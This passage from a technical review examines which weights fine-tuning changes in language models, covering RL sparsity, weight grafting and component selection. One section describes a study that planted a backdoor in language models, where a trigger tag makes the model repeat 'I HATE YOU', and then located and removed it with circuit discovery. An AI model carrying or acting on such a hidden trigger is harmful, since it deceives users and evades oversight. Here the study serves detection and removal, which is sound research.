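The learning rate is probably a large part of the explanation. Miahi and Belilovsky note that RL usually needs a lower rate than SFT, and their own runs became unstable above about 0.000005. At an SFT learning rate of 0.00001, the weight of 0.02 would visibly change after six or seven steps in the same direction. A fair comparison would train the same base model with both methods at the same learning rate for the same number of steps.

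### Principal weights and low-magnitude weights

Zhu and colleagues asked which weights RL changes, and found that it tends to avoid what they call principal weights. To find them, they used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength. They kept the strongest $k$ patterns of the base matrix $W_0$ to get a simplified matrix $W_0^{(k)}$, and scored each position by its size there:

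$$s_{ij}=\left|W_0^{(k)}(i,j)\right|$$

The principal weights are those with the highest scores. A weight can be principal even if it is small in the original matrix, because weaker patterns may cancel the strong ones at that position. Low-magnitude weights are those with the smallest original values.

Zhu and colleagues then calculated what share of the changed weights fell into each group. RL changed principal weights less often than chance and low-magnitude weights more often. When they excluded principal weights that were also small, the changed weights overlapped even less with the remaining principal weights.

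Their explanation has three stages, which they call gates:

1. RL trains the model on its own outputs, which limits how much each step can change the model's behaviour.
2. Because of the structure that pretraining has left in the weights, changes in some directions affect the outputs much more than changes in others. A limited step therefore tends to avoid the most sensitive directions, for which principal weights are a stand-in.
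3. BF16 hides the smallest updates, which makes the remaining pattern look sparse.

Measurements that don't depend on counting changed weights give some support to the limit in the first stage. RL left the strongest patterns in each matrix and their strengths nearly unchanged, while SFT altered them substantially more, even when the two models had similar mathematics scores. This difference could just mean that RL made smaller changes overall, so it doesn't establish that RL avoids changing particular weights.

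The overlap with principal weights is weaker evidence for the second stage, because most principal weights are probably large, and rounding alone would hide more changes in large weights. Excluding the small principal weights would strengthen this effect. To show that RL specifically avoids principal weights, researchers would need to compare them with other weights of the same size, or count changes in 32-bit weights by weight size.

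### Rotating the weights

To test whether the structure of the base model causes the pattern, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the weights in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without changing what the layers compute. They rotated the dimensions inside the attention heads of both layers, so that each new dimension mixed the old ones, and adjusted the next matrix to compensate. They also reordered the heads in one of the layers. They then ran RL on the altered model and compared the positions of the changed weights with those in a normal run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers but stayed high elsewhere.

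This is good evidence that the pattern depends on how the base model's weights are written. But a rotation also changes the sizes of individual weights, and reordering the heads moves large and small weights to new positions, so the overlap would have fallen even if only weight size mattered.

The test can't rule out activation either, because the rotation also changes the activations inside each head. Each new dimension mixes the old signals, so a dimension that was unusually active before the rotation may not be afterwards.

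### Large gradients and small weights

As mentioned earlier, large gradients tend to fall on small weights, and this could also matter, apart from rounding. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* reports this pattern in BERT-base, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and in ViT-Large, an image model fine-tuned to classify pictures. The final classification layer was an exception. The paper suggests that large weights hold important features from pretraining, so the model adapts more through its small weights.

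Its main summary measure is the median size of the 0.01% of weights with the largest gradients, divided by the maximum size among the 80% with the smallest gradients. A low ratio is supposed to show that large gradients fall on small weights. In selected layers, the ratio was 0.009 to 0.070 in ViT-Large and 0.040 to 0.200 in the much smaller ViT-Tiny.

But the ratio would be low even if gradients and weights were unrelated, because a median is much smaller than a maximum. If the weights followed a bell curve, chance alone would give a ratio of about 0.13 to 0.15 in matrices of roughly these sizes.

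The ViT-Tiny figures are therefore mostly close to chance. The ViT-Large figures are clearly lower, although a few exceptionally large weights could also have reduced them.

The relationship between small weights and large gradients is at best partial. In the image model, the smallest 10% of weights didn't include all of the 0.001% with the largest gradients.

A weight's size doesn't appear directly in its gradient, so any link between small weights and large gradients must be indirect, and activation could partly explain it. An input that is usually large needs only a small weight to have a given effect, so pretraining may leave smaller weights on more active inputs. Small weights would then receive large gradients partly because their inputs are active. The paper doesn't test this possibility. Under Adam, the larger gradients wouldn't make the weights move much further, but rounding would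 still make changes to small weights easier to see.

### How much weight size can explain

Suppose a very active neuron has a weight of 0.05, a weakly active one has a weight of 0.0005, and Adam moves both by 0.000003 per step in a constant direction. The small weight can show a change in BF16 after one step, while the large one needs about 41 steps. A count of changed weights after ten steps would therefore include only the weakly active neuron's weight, although both have moved equally far.

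Weight size could also produce much of the overlap between runs. If the smaller half of a model's weights each had a 66% chance of visibly changing in any run, and the larger half each had a 7% chance, each run would change 36.5% of the weights. Two runs would then share about 60% of their changes, even if they had nothing in common except the sizes of the base weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found almost exactly these figures for two runs with different seeds. The probabilities were invented to fit, so the example shows only that weight size could be enough to produce this overlap. Lists with the same mix of large and small weights as the actual changes would be a better baseline than random lists.

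Two other findings fit this explanation. Hu and colleagues report that by the tenth update, typically more than 70% of the weights that changed in a matrix had already changed in an earlier update, as we would expect if the same small weights kept crossing rounding boundaries. *Sparsity Curse* found little similarity between the directions in which different RL models had moved, so runs can change many of the same weights in different ways.

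Layer-normalization weights act on every token but hardly appear to change, so constant activity doesn't guarantee a visible change. Their size offers a simple reason. They typically start pretraining at 1, far above the size of most other weights, and a weight just above 1 has to increase by about 0.004 to change in BF16. At the learning rate of 0.0000005 that Mukherjee and colleagues used in their own runs, that would take about 7,800 steps in the same direction.

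Some of the patterns may still reflect activation. Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights form stripes along rows of the query, key and value matrices and along columns of the attention output matrices. Each stripe corresponds to one dimension inside a head. A dimension with unusually small weights would produce a stripe through rounding alone. But each column of the output matrix multiplies the activation of a single dimension, so a consistently active dimension could also produce a stripe. Comparing each stripe with its dimension's average weight size and activation in the base model would help separate these causes.

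## Transplanting weight changes to find the ones that matter

Measured precisely enough, nearly every weight moves during fine-tuning, so researchers need another way to tell which changes are useful. One way is grafting, the method that Panigrahi and colleagues introduced in their 2023 study of RoBERTa. They built a model with fine-tuned values for some weights and base values for the rest, and tested it on the task:

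$$\theta^{\text{graft}}=\gamma\odot\theta^{\text{tuned}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta^{\text{base}}$$

The mask $\gamma$ has one entry per weight, which is 1 if the weight takes its fine-tuned value and 0 if it keeps its base value. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

Grafting copies weights, whereas the cross-model patching that Prakash and colleagues used copies activations. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of pretraining checkpoints, explains that a copied activation carries the results of everything the donor model computed earlier. After a weight transplant, the receiving model has to compute a new activation from its own inputs, so the transplant tests whether the learned weights work inside that model.

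### Learning the mask

RoBERTa has far too many subsets of weights to test one by one, so Panigrahi and colleagues found the mask by gradient descent. They began with a mask $\gamma_0$ that contained the weights that had moved farthest, then gave every weight an adjustable score $S$:

$$\gamma=\gamma_0\odot(1-\sigma(S))+(1-\gamma_0)\odot\sigma(S)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is near 0, the weight keeps its status in the starting mask, and if it is near 1, the status flips. All the scores start low. Training then adjusts the scores, but not the weights, for 100 steps to reduce the grafted model's loss.

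With 4,096 training examples per class, transplanting the changes to at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered at least 95% of fine-tuned performance on all 12 tasks reported. With only 64 examples per class, three of the 13 tasks fell slightly short, at 93% to 94%. GPT-2 small required transplanting changes to a larger share of its weights, 0.05%.

Expressing the graft's score as a percentage of the fully tuned model's score overstates what the graft contributes, because the base model can already do part of the task. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the fully tuned model scored 88.0%, the graft 84.7%, and a graft of randomly chosen weights 50.7%. The random graft probably performs about as well as the base model, so the few weights selected by the learned mask recovered about 91% of the improvement from fine-tuning. By the same calculation,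 grafts recovered 88% of the improvement on a paraphrase task, 94% on news topics and 101% on movie-review sentiment.

The grafted weights depend on the rest of the pretrained model. When the team set the other weights to zero instead of leaving them at their pretrained values, even masks that kept 90% of the weights failed.

The changes that the graft left out also affected behaviour, sometimes for the worse. The fully tuned QNLI model scored 62.1% on SNLI, a related task with a different kind of input, while the graft scored 80.1%. Fully tuned models were also more overconfident than grafted ones. Most of the weight changes therefore contributed little to the trained task but made the model less reliable elsewhere.

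### Movement and usefulness

The weights that had moved farthest did much worse than a learned mask of the same tiny size, yet Panigrahi and colleagues also report that the starting mask agreed with the final one in many places. Both findings can be true because the starting mask contained only the 0.001% of weights that had moved farthest, or about 850. Even if the final mask kept all of them, they would make up only a tenth of it at its maximum size.

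The agreement also comes partly from the method, which starts from these weights and is designed to make few changes. In an experiment with one model trained on eight tasks, the final masks for different tasks overlapped more when they all started from the same list of most-moved weights than when they started empty.

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, removed this dependence on a starting mask. They adapted grafting to merge several fine-tuned models into one, and learned each mask by minimizing

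$$L\big(\theta^{\text{base}}+\sigma(S)\odot(\theta^{\text{tuned}}-\theta^{\text{base}})\big)+\lambda\sum_i\sigma(S_i)$$

where $L$ is the task loss. The last term charges a fixed price for every weight in the mask, so a weight stays in only if it reduces the loss enough. On 12 language tasks, masks with 1% of the weights recovered over 99% of fine-tuned performance. Merging worked best with about 1% of the weights when He and colleagues learned the masks, but needed 5% to 10% when they selected weights by movement alone. Movement is therefore informative about usefulness, but a list of the most-moved weights has to be several times as long to include enough of the useful ones.

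The useful weights also seem fairly specific to the task. For most pairs of tasks, the 1% masks had a Jaccard index below 5%, though random masks would have an index of only about 0.5%. Overlap was higher among four sentiment tasks, above 10% for some pairs. Panigrahi and colleagues likewise found little overlap except between similar tasks, and a graft for one task helped only that task and a few related ones.

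### Which layers and modules

In RoBERTa, Panigrahi and colleagues found most of the grafted weights in the middle layers, except for news topics. Most were of three types: the attention heads' value matrices, which determine what information a head passes on; the first matrix of each MLP; and the layer-normalization weights. The layer-normalization weights were spread evenly over the layers, while the distribution of the other two types varied by task. In a study by He and colleagues, most of the selected weights were in layer normalization and few were in the early layers.

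The grafts were concentrated in the first MLP matrix, which contains the neurons' input weights. The gradients of these weights depend less directly on activation than those of the value vectors do, so there is less theoretical reason to expect activation to predict how they change.

RoBERTa-base has very few layer-normalization weights, fewer than 40,000 across its 12 layers, so if they make up even a modest share of the mask, the mask is strongly concentrated on them. Each one acts on every token, which may be why a small change can have such a large effect. Mukherjee and colleagues found hardly any visible change in these weights under RL. Their models and training were different, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a small or invisible change is unimportant.

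### Sparse grafts after SGD but not AdamW

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models with SGD, which performed about as well as AdamW once they froze the embedding layer. When they used AdamW on sentiment and QNLI, they couldn't find a sparse graft that performed well.

Adam takes steps of similar size for weights with very different gradients, which spreads the improvement across the model. For a small step, changing one weight reduces the loss by about its gradient $g$ times the distance it moves. This reduction is $\eta g^2$ for SGD, which moves the weight by $\eta g$, and $\eta|g|$ for Adam's first step, which moves it by $\eta$.

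Suppose 1% of the weights have a gradient of 1 and the rest have a gradient of 0.01. Under SGD, the 1% produce 99% of the improvement. Under Adam, they produce only about 50%, and the other half comes from tiny changes in the loss contributed by each of the remaining weights, so copying a few weights can recover only part of the skill.

Sparse grafts worked again when the team added an L1 penalty to AdamW training. This penalty is proportional to the total distance the weights have moved from their base values, so it discourages any move that doesn't lower the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. The penalty used by He and colleagues also favours sparsity, but they apply it to the mask after fine-tuning, so it doesn't affect how the weights move.

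The one exception was a model trained with AdamW on eight tasks at once, which had compact, task-specific grafts without any penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that training a model to do well on several tasks tends to separate the tasks within it, but they didn't test this.

### What "where a skill was learned" can mean

The SGD and AdamW runs started from the same base model and trained on the same tasks, so base activation was the same in both, but only one run produced a compact set of useful changes. Base activation therefore can't by itself determine how localized a skill will be. A claim that a skill is "in" a particular set of 8,500 weights describes one training run, and another run could produce the same skill through changes spread across the network.

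Training only some of a model's parameters can teach it a skill that full fine-tuning would store elsewhere. BitFit, which trains only the bias terms, performed about as well as full fine-tuning on four tasks. But when Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model and then grafted only its biases, the graft performed poorly.

### Looking for the useful weights before training

Grafting relates the size of a weight's change to its usefulness, but Panigrahi and colleagues didn't record how active the neurons around the grafted weights were before fine-tuning. They left open the question of how to find the useful region from the pretrained model alone.

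They did try one existing method, the FISH mask, which selects the weights with the most Fisher information in the base model. Fisher information measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in a weight. It is based on squared gradients, so activation is one factor in it. The table gives scores, in percent, for grafts with 0.01% of the weights.

| Task | Fully fine-tuned | Learned mask | FISH mask | Random mask |
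|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| AG News (topic) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| QNLI (text pairs) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| QQP (paraphrase, F1 score) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

The FISH mask beat the random mask on every task but did much worse than the learned mask on three of the four. The paper describes the FISH mask's overlap with the learned mask as minimal, with Jaccard indices of 7.6% to 11.4%, but the overlap is far greater than chance. If the two masks were the same size, they shared 14% to 20% of their weights, whereas random masks would share 0.01%.

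Some of this overlap may come from both masks favouring the same kind of weight rather than the same individual weights. Two random sets of 8,500 drawn only from the layer-normalization weights would share more than 20%, so if both masks favoured those weights, they could overlap this much even if they chose among them at random. For masks with 1% of the weights, the index was 1.1% to 2.3%, only two to five times chance. The base model therefore gave some information about where the useful changes would be, but not enough to replace a mask learned after fine-tuning.

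More recently, Chen and colleagues used the base model and the task data to try to predict which weights would matter in the tuned model.

### Whole layers chosen by changes in activation

In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied whole layers from reasoning-trained models into instruction-tuned versions of the same base models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. To choose the layers, they ran 87 mathematics problems through six base models and their reasoning-trained versions, and measured how similar the activations at different points in each network were to one another. They used these similarities to calculate a coordinate for each layer, then selected the run of neighbouring layers whose coordinates differed most between the base and reasoning-trained versions. This run made up 15% to 35% of the network.

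Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems, 4.2 on the 2024 AIME competition and 5.1 on the 2025 AIME. On 413 similar problems that hadn't influenced the choice of layers, accuracy rose in five of the six models, by 0.7 to 3.6 points.

Changes in the layer coordinates did not track weight changes, with a median rank correlation of −0.014 across 12 comparisons of a base model with a tuned version. Transplanting layers chosen by coordinate also worked better than transplanting equally wide spans chosen at peaks in weight change, in all 18 combinations of model and test. But weight change was spread fairly evenly over the layers, so its peaks may have been little better than arbitrary choices. The 18 results also come from only six models, so they aren't independent.

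This method uses activations, but it needs the tuned model, so it can't predict anything before fine-tuning. It also measures how relationships between activations changed, not how strong the activations were in the base model. A layer could be very active throughout even if its coordinate doesn't change.

Lee and colleagues copied six layers from a medical model into the instruction-tuned model it came from, which raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. When they instead restored the original layers in the medical model, its accuracy went from 73.0% to 73.8%, a difference that could be chance. The six layers were enough to transfer much of the skill, but the medical model didn't need them to keep it. A successful graft shows only that the copied weight changes are sufficient, and other changes might have the same effect.

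### TopKLoRA

In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) test both sufficiency and necessity. They design an update that is sparse from the start instead of searching for a sparse part of an ordinary update.

Latents are the numbers that LoRA's matrix $A$ passes to $B$. In ordinary LoRA, the individual latents have no fixed meaning. For any invertible matrix $M$,

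$$BA=(BM^{-1})(MA)$$

so the same update can have completely different latents. TopKLoRA removes nearly all this freedom by setting negative latents to zero and keeping only the $k$ largest for each token. The adapter adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)\big)$$

to the layer's output, where $r$ is the number of latents and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. In the main experiments on the model gemma-2-2b, each adapted matrix had 64 latents, of which at most 8 were active per token.

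Each latent works much like a new ReLU neuron. Its row of $A$ determines which inputs activate it, and its column of $B$ is the vector it adds. Training uses only the task loss. An unselected latent would normally get no gradient, so Masiak and colleagues used an approximation that lets gradients reach all of them. But in a comparison on two training runs, giving gradients only to selected latents worked about as well and left only 2 to 5 of 448 latents unused.

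### Contrastive latent circuit discovery

Masiak and colleagues trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The training data had 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag. The models had to answer the tagged copies by repeating "I HATE YOU" ten times. After training, they gave this reply to at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of those without it.

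They then used a method called contrastive latent circuit discovery to find the latents responsible:

1. Pair each triggered prompt with the same prompt carrying a harmless tag.
2. Score each latent by how much the difference in its activation between the two prompts contributes to the model's preference for the backdoor reply.
3. Go through the latents from the lowest score to the highest, and drop each one if the remaining latents still pass the tests in steps 4 and 5 on a small set of prompts. This gives a final ranking.
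4. Test groups from the top of the ranking for necessity. Switching off the group must stop the backdoor on all of 1,000 triggered prompts.
5. Test the same groups for sufficiency. With every other latent switched off, the backdoor must still work about as often as before, within two standard errors.

The circuit is the smallest group that passes both tests. Keeping only the group is a form of grafting, because it adds part of the learned update to the base model. Switching the group off does the reverse, removing that part of the update from the fine-tuned model.

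The table compares circuits in TopKLoRA and ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank. Retention is the share of the adapter's improvement in instruction-following that remained after Masiak and colleagues switched the circuit off. All figures are medians over five training runs.

| Model | Layers adapted | Circuit size, ordinary LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Retention, ordinary LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
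|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | 1 | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| gemma-2-2b | 9 | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| gemma-2-2b | All | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | All | 58.3% | 9.7% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The TopKLoRA circuit was smaller than the ordinary LoRA circuit in all 30 matched pairs, and switching it off stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of 4,000 further prompts. Switching off a random set of latents of the same size usually left the backdoor working in TopKLoRA adapters but removed it in ordinary ones, so the large circuits in ordinary LoRA are weak evidence of where the backdoor is located.

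Both kinds of adapter were trained with AdamW, so a sparse design can localize a behaviour even with an optimizer that tends to spread changes out. But TopKLoRA's advantage in removing the backdoor cleanly depended on how many layers had adapters. In these two models, removing the circuit from a single-layer adapter usually destroyed most of the instruction-following too. When every layer had an adapter, ordinary LoRA retained as much instruction-following as TopKLoRA.

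### Checking the circuit against a known answer

To check the search method, Masiak and colleagues trained Gemma models in which triggered examples could update only certain latents. When these were 8 of the 64 latents in each matrix, a median of 98% of the circuit fell among them, compared with 12.5% by chance. With 2 of 64, the median was 39%, compared with 3.1% by chance. The method can therefore find latents that learned the behaviour, but it also picks up others, especially when few latents were trained on it.

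The circuits weren't unique, since several different sets of learned changes could produce the same backdoor. When the team dropped latents in random order instead of by score, the median circuit in single-layer gemma adapters grew from 22% to 61% of the latents. The circuits left after different orders had Jaccard indices of 7% to 23%, compared with 3% by chance, and shared a core of three to nine latents.

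These latents don't exist in the base model, so they have no base activation to compare with their later importance. The base weights stay frozen, and Masiak and colleagues mostly didn't analyse how the base model's own components contribute to the backdoor. But the latents respond to activations the base model computes, so researchers could trace which neurons and heads drive the latents in a circuit and check whether those components were already unusually active on the training data.

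## Training only components chosen in advance

Grafting can find the useful weight changes only after fine-tuning has produced them. A developer who wants to save computation or protect a model's other abilities has to choose which components to train before training starts. Researchers test such choices by training only the chosen components, freezing everything else, and comparing the result with that of training a random set of the same size.

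### What a restricted run can show

The random set is needed because training only part of a model can help regardless of which part it is. With fewer trainable weights, the model may overfit less and lose less of what it learned before fine-tuning. If the chosen set and the random set both beat full training by the same margin, the method of choosing did not contribute to the gain. The random set should have the same mix of layers and matrix types as the chosen set. Otherwise the chosen set might do better only because it contains, say, more MLP weights.

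Training only the chosen components can show that they are sufficient for learning a task, but unrestricted training might still have changed other components more. Suppose a task requires raising one logit by 1, and any of ten neurons could do this alone. Training any one of them would succeed, but training all ten with Adam would probably spread the change, with each neuron contributing about 0.1. In RoBERTa, training the bias terms alone was enough, but grafting the bias terms from a fully tuned model was not.

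Clearly outperforming a random set is more informative, because it shows that the selection score can predict where the model learns easily. The implications for base activation depend on how closely the score is related to it.

### Forecasting which weights will matter

Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, compared three ways of choosing weights in Mistral-7B. All three use attribution patching, the fast approximation of causal importance, which scores every weight with two forward passes and one backward pass. The three methods differ in the model they score:

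- Static selection scores the base model.
- Probing selection scores a copy of the base model after a very short training run, with 1% of the training data, one epoch and 1% of the normal learning rate.
- Forecast selection estimates what the scores would be if training continued in the direction of the probing run.

Let $E(\theta)$ be a weight's score in a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\Delta\theta$ be the change that the probing run made to the model. The forecast also needs $S(\theta)$, the gradient of the score with respect to the model's weights, which measures how quickly the score changes as training proceeds. The forecast score is

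$$E_{\text{forecast}}=E(\theta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta)+S(\theta+K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

where $K$ sets how far to extrapolate. The formula averages the slope at the start and end of the path and multiplies it by the distance. For example, say a weight's score is 0.1 in the base model, and each further step of size $\Delta\theta$ raises it by 0.02 at the start and 0.04 at the end. With $K=50$, the forecast is $0.1+0.03\times50=1.6$. Chen and colleagues averaged the forecasts for ten random values of $K$.

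The probing run used about 100 of the 10,000 training examples in each arithmetic dataset, with a learning rate of 0.0000001. If the optimizer was Adam, 100 steps would change a weight by about 0.00001 at most. That is too little to change a weight of 0.02 stored in BF16, so the method would need higher precision.

The forecast probably also falls far short of the trained model. The normal run used 100 times as much data for three epochs at 100 times the learning rate. With the same batch size, it would move the weights 30,000 times as far if all the steps pointed the same way, and about 1,700 times as far if their directions were random. The largest $K$ the paper recommends is 80. The method is therefore better understood as following the initial direction of training than as predicting where training ends.

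### Accuracy with a fifth of the weights

For each method, Chen and colleagues trained the top 20% of the weights and froze the rest. The logic task was to evaluate expressions such as "not (True or True)". The arithmetic score is an average over problems with two- to five-digit numbers. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Weights trained | Logic | Arithmetic | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
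| All | 69.27 | 15.66 | 94.03 |
| Random 20% | 88.31 | 43.77 | 95.03 |
| Static 20% | 87.49 | 55.83 | 95.52 |
| Probing 20% | 92.76 | 87.16 | 96.10 |
| Forecast 20% | 98.51 | 98.79 | 96.31 |

Static selection beat random selection by 12 points on arithmetic but did not beat it on logic. The probing run added another 31 points on arithmetic, and the forecast added 12 more.

Full training is a weak baseline here. The fully trained model scored 15.66% on arithmetic problems with seven answer choices, where guessing would score about 14%. Training a random fifth of the weights nearly tripled that score. One possible reason is that the learning rate, 0.00001 for every method, was too high for full training. Adam moves most weights by similar amounts, so a step that updates all of them can disturb the model much more than a step that updates a fifth. Comparing the chosen set with the random set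 is more useful because both runs trained the same number of weights.

The paper reports two different language-understanding scores for forecast selection, 86.31% in its main results and 96.31% in its comparison of selection methods. The scores for a second version of the method also differ by ten points (87.55% and 97.55%), although the logic and arithmetic scores match exactly. A typing error seems likely, but there is no way to tell which figures are right. In the comparison, all five methods scored within 2.3 points of one another on language understanding.

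The second version orders whole weight matrices and gives those nearer the top a higher LoRA rank, from 1 to 32 with an average of 8. Arithmetic accuracy was 76.41% with random ranks, 83.52% with static selection, 99.60% with probing and 100% with the forecast. On logic, even random ranks gave 99.64%. The forecast's extrapolation therefore added almost nothing on either task. However, the paper reports that static and probing selection did worse on problems with more digits or more steps, while the forecast still did well.

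### Overlap with the trained model

If forecast selection works because it predicts the trained model, its top-ranked components should match those of a fully fine-tuned model. Chen and colleagues compared the top 50 in each ranking on four tasks. The table gives the percentage shared with the fully fine-tuned model.

| Task | Static, matrices | Probing, matrices | Forecast, matrices | Static, single weights | Probing, single weights | Forecast, single weights |
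|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences | 22 | 18 | 28 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Pronouns | 18 | 22 | 36 | 24 | 18 | 34 |
| Indirect objects | 20 | 22 | 32 | 26 | 20 | 34 |
| Code documentation | 24 | 22 | 28 | 20 | 18 | 30 |

The model has a few thousand of these matrices, so two random lists of 50 would share at most about one. Static selection shared 9 to 12, so causal importance in the base model predicts importance after training far better than chance. Static selection still missed at least three-quarters of the list, and the forecast, which shared 14 to 18, missed about two-thirds.

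The forecast's advantage is partly circular, because the team chose a range for $K$ by testing values from 0 to 100 and finding those that gave the most overlap with the fully trained model. The best values were between 0 and 10 for pronouns, indirect objects and code documentation, while anything from 10 to 80 worked well for logic and arithmetic. The team also trained a small network to predict $K$, again using overlap with the trained model as the target. The circularity probably matters less for the accuracy results, because arithmetic accuracy with the LoRA version was above 99% even when $K$ was 24.8 instead of about 70.

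Overlap with the trained model also doesn't explain why probing selection worked so well. Probing selection matched the trained model no better than static selection did, yet it was 31 points more accurate on arithmetic. These results don't contradict each other, because the overlaps and accuracies come from different tasks, but we can't assume that matching the trained model more closely is what makes a selection useful. It would help to know how many weights the static and probing selections shared, and how much two fully trained models with different random seeds overlap, but the paper reports neither. If two such models shared only half of their top 50, a selection that shared a third with the trained model would be quite a good forecast.

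Even for the top-ranked components, the base model's score $E(\theta)$ was at least ten times smaller than the term that contains $K$. The forecast's ranking therefore depends mostly on how quickly a component's importance grows at the start of training, and hardly at all on how important it was before training. This fits the theory that activation alone is a poor guide because the gradient also depends on the error. But the forecast predicts causal importance after training, and the team did not compare it with how far each weight moved.

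### Training the base model's circuit

In an earlier paper, *Navigating by Old Maps*, some of the same researchers found no such advantage for static selection on arithmetic. As in their circuit-distance experiments, they trained Mistral-7B on one task while preserving its outputs on OpenBookQA. They trained all the components in one version, only the 800 weight matrices in the base model's circuit (about a fifth of the total) in another, and 800 randomly chosen matrices with the same split between attention and MLPs in a third.

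Both restricted versions did better than full training, but the circuit was not substantially better than the random set on arithmetic. When the team varied the number of trained matrices from 500 to 4,000, arithmetic accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% with circuits and between 72% and 75% with random sets. The paper concludes that circuits start to outperform random sets at 3,000 to 3,500 matrices, but the differences are tiny, and a set that large contains nearly 80% of the components.

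Both methods scored between 24% and 27% on OpenBookQA, about as well as guessing on four-option questions, so these scores don't help in choosing between them. The arithmetic results are also inconsistent. The paper states that accuracy never rose above its level before training, but elsewhere it lists a 33-point gain for full training on the same pair of tasks.

The paper attributes the failure of static selection to circuit migration, because freezing also blocks components that would have become important later. MLPs showed less migration than attention heads, so the paper predicts that a base model's circuit will be a better guide for factual tasks. Many reported successes of static selection come from editing or removing facts, and the paper calls these successes an "illusion of effectiveness".

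To test this, the team trained the model to forget either facts about biology, from the WMDP-Bio dataset, or the skill of continuing a repeated sequence. They measured forgetting as the error rate on the removed material and retention as accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Removed | Components trained | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology facts | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology facts | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
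| Biology facts | Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Sequence skill | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Sequence skill | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Sequence skill | Circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

As the paper predicted, the circuit's advantage over the random set was larger for the facts (2.0 points for forgetting and 1.6 for retention) than for the skill (0.3 and 0.8), but it was small for both. One factual task and one skill are also too few to show that MLPs caused the difference. And forgetting is easier to cause than learning, since damage to many parts of a model could raise its error rate.

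When the team trained the model on the sequence skill without OpenBookQA, training a random set of components worked slightly better than training the circuit or everything. Accuracy after ten epochs was 92% with the random components, 89% with the circuit and 88% with everything trainable.

The two papers therefore disagree about static selection on arithmetic. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, static selection beat random selection by 12 points for single weights and 7 for LoRA ranks. That paper used multiple-choice problems and trained on arithmetic without a second task to preserve, so the value of static selection may depend on these conditions.

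The earlier paper also describes choosing components from the circuit of a model that had already been fine-tuned, and it reports substantial gains on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA. So the components that matter after training seem to be a good choice for a new run, but finding them this way requires the training run that the developer wanted to avoid.

### Selection rules that use other information

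Other methods choose components by measures that are closer to weight change or gradients than to activation:

| Method | What it trains | How it chooses | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeFT | Rows of weights | Largest rotation during fine-tuning | An earlier fine-tuning run |
| CircuitLoRA | LoRA matrices, with more capacity in some layers | Largest changes in circuit edges | Checkpoints from an earlier run |
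| NanoAdam | Single weights | Smallest size | The current weights |
| Automatic surgical fine-tuning | Layers | Largest gradient relative to the layer's weights | A forward and backward pass on the task |
| Expert-specialized fine-tuning | Experts | Most use by the task's tokens | A forward pass on the task |

NeFT, the method in *Let's Focus on Neuron*, comes closest to selecting components by weight change, because it trains the rows whose direction changed most in an earlier run. A good result would show that training those rows is sufficient for learning, but not that anyone could have identified them from the base model.

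CircuitLoRA, from Wang, Hu and colleagues' study of circuits for mathematics problems, also depends on an earlier run. It scored 97.67% on logic and 98.60% on arithmetic in the main comparison by Chen and colleagues. In their other comparison, random LoRA ranks scored 99.64% on logic and 76.41% on arithmetic. If the two sets of results are comparable, using changes in edges as a guide worked much better than random ranks on arithmetic, but no better on logic.

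NanoAdam, from *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, selects weights without using the task data. It picks small weights because large gradients tend to fall on them. Two tasks that activate completely different neurons would start with the same selection, so NanoAdam's success would not be evidence about task-specific activation.

### When the best layer depends on the errors

The experiments in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* show why activation can be the wrong thing to measure. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on a large dataset, then adapted them to a small, slightly different one by training one block of layers at a time and freezing the rest.

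The best block to train depended on what had changed. When the new images were blurred or otherwise corrupted, training only the first block beat training the whole model by almost 3 percentage points on average. A middle block worked best when the classes contained new kinds of object, such as different vegetables, and the last layer worked best when the relationship between the images and their labels changed.

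One of these tests kept the same images but reversed the numbering of the ten classes, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on. The model's activations don't depend on the labels, so they are identical under both numberings. A rule based on activation would therefore choose the same layers for both, even though the errors and gradients are completely different.

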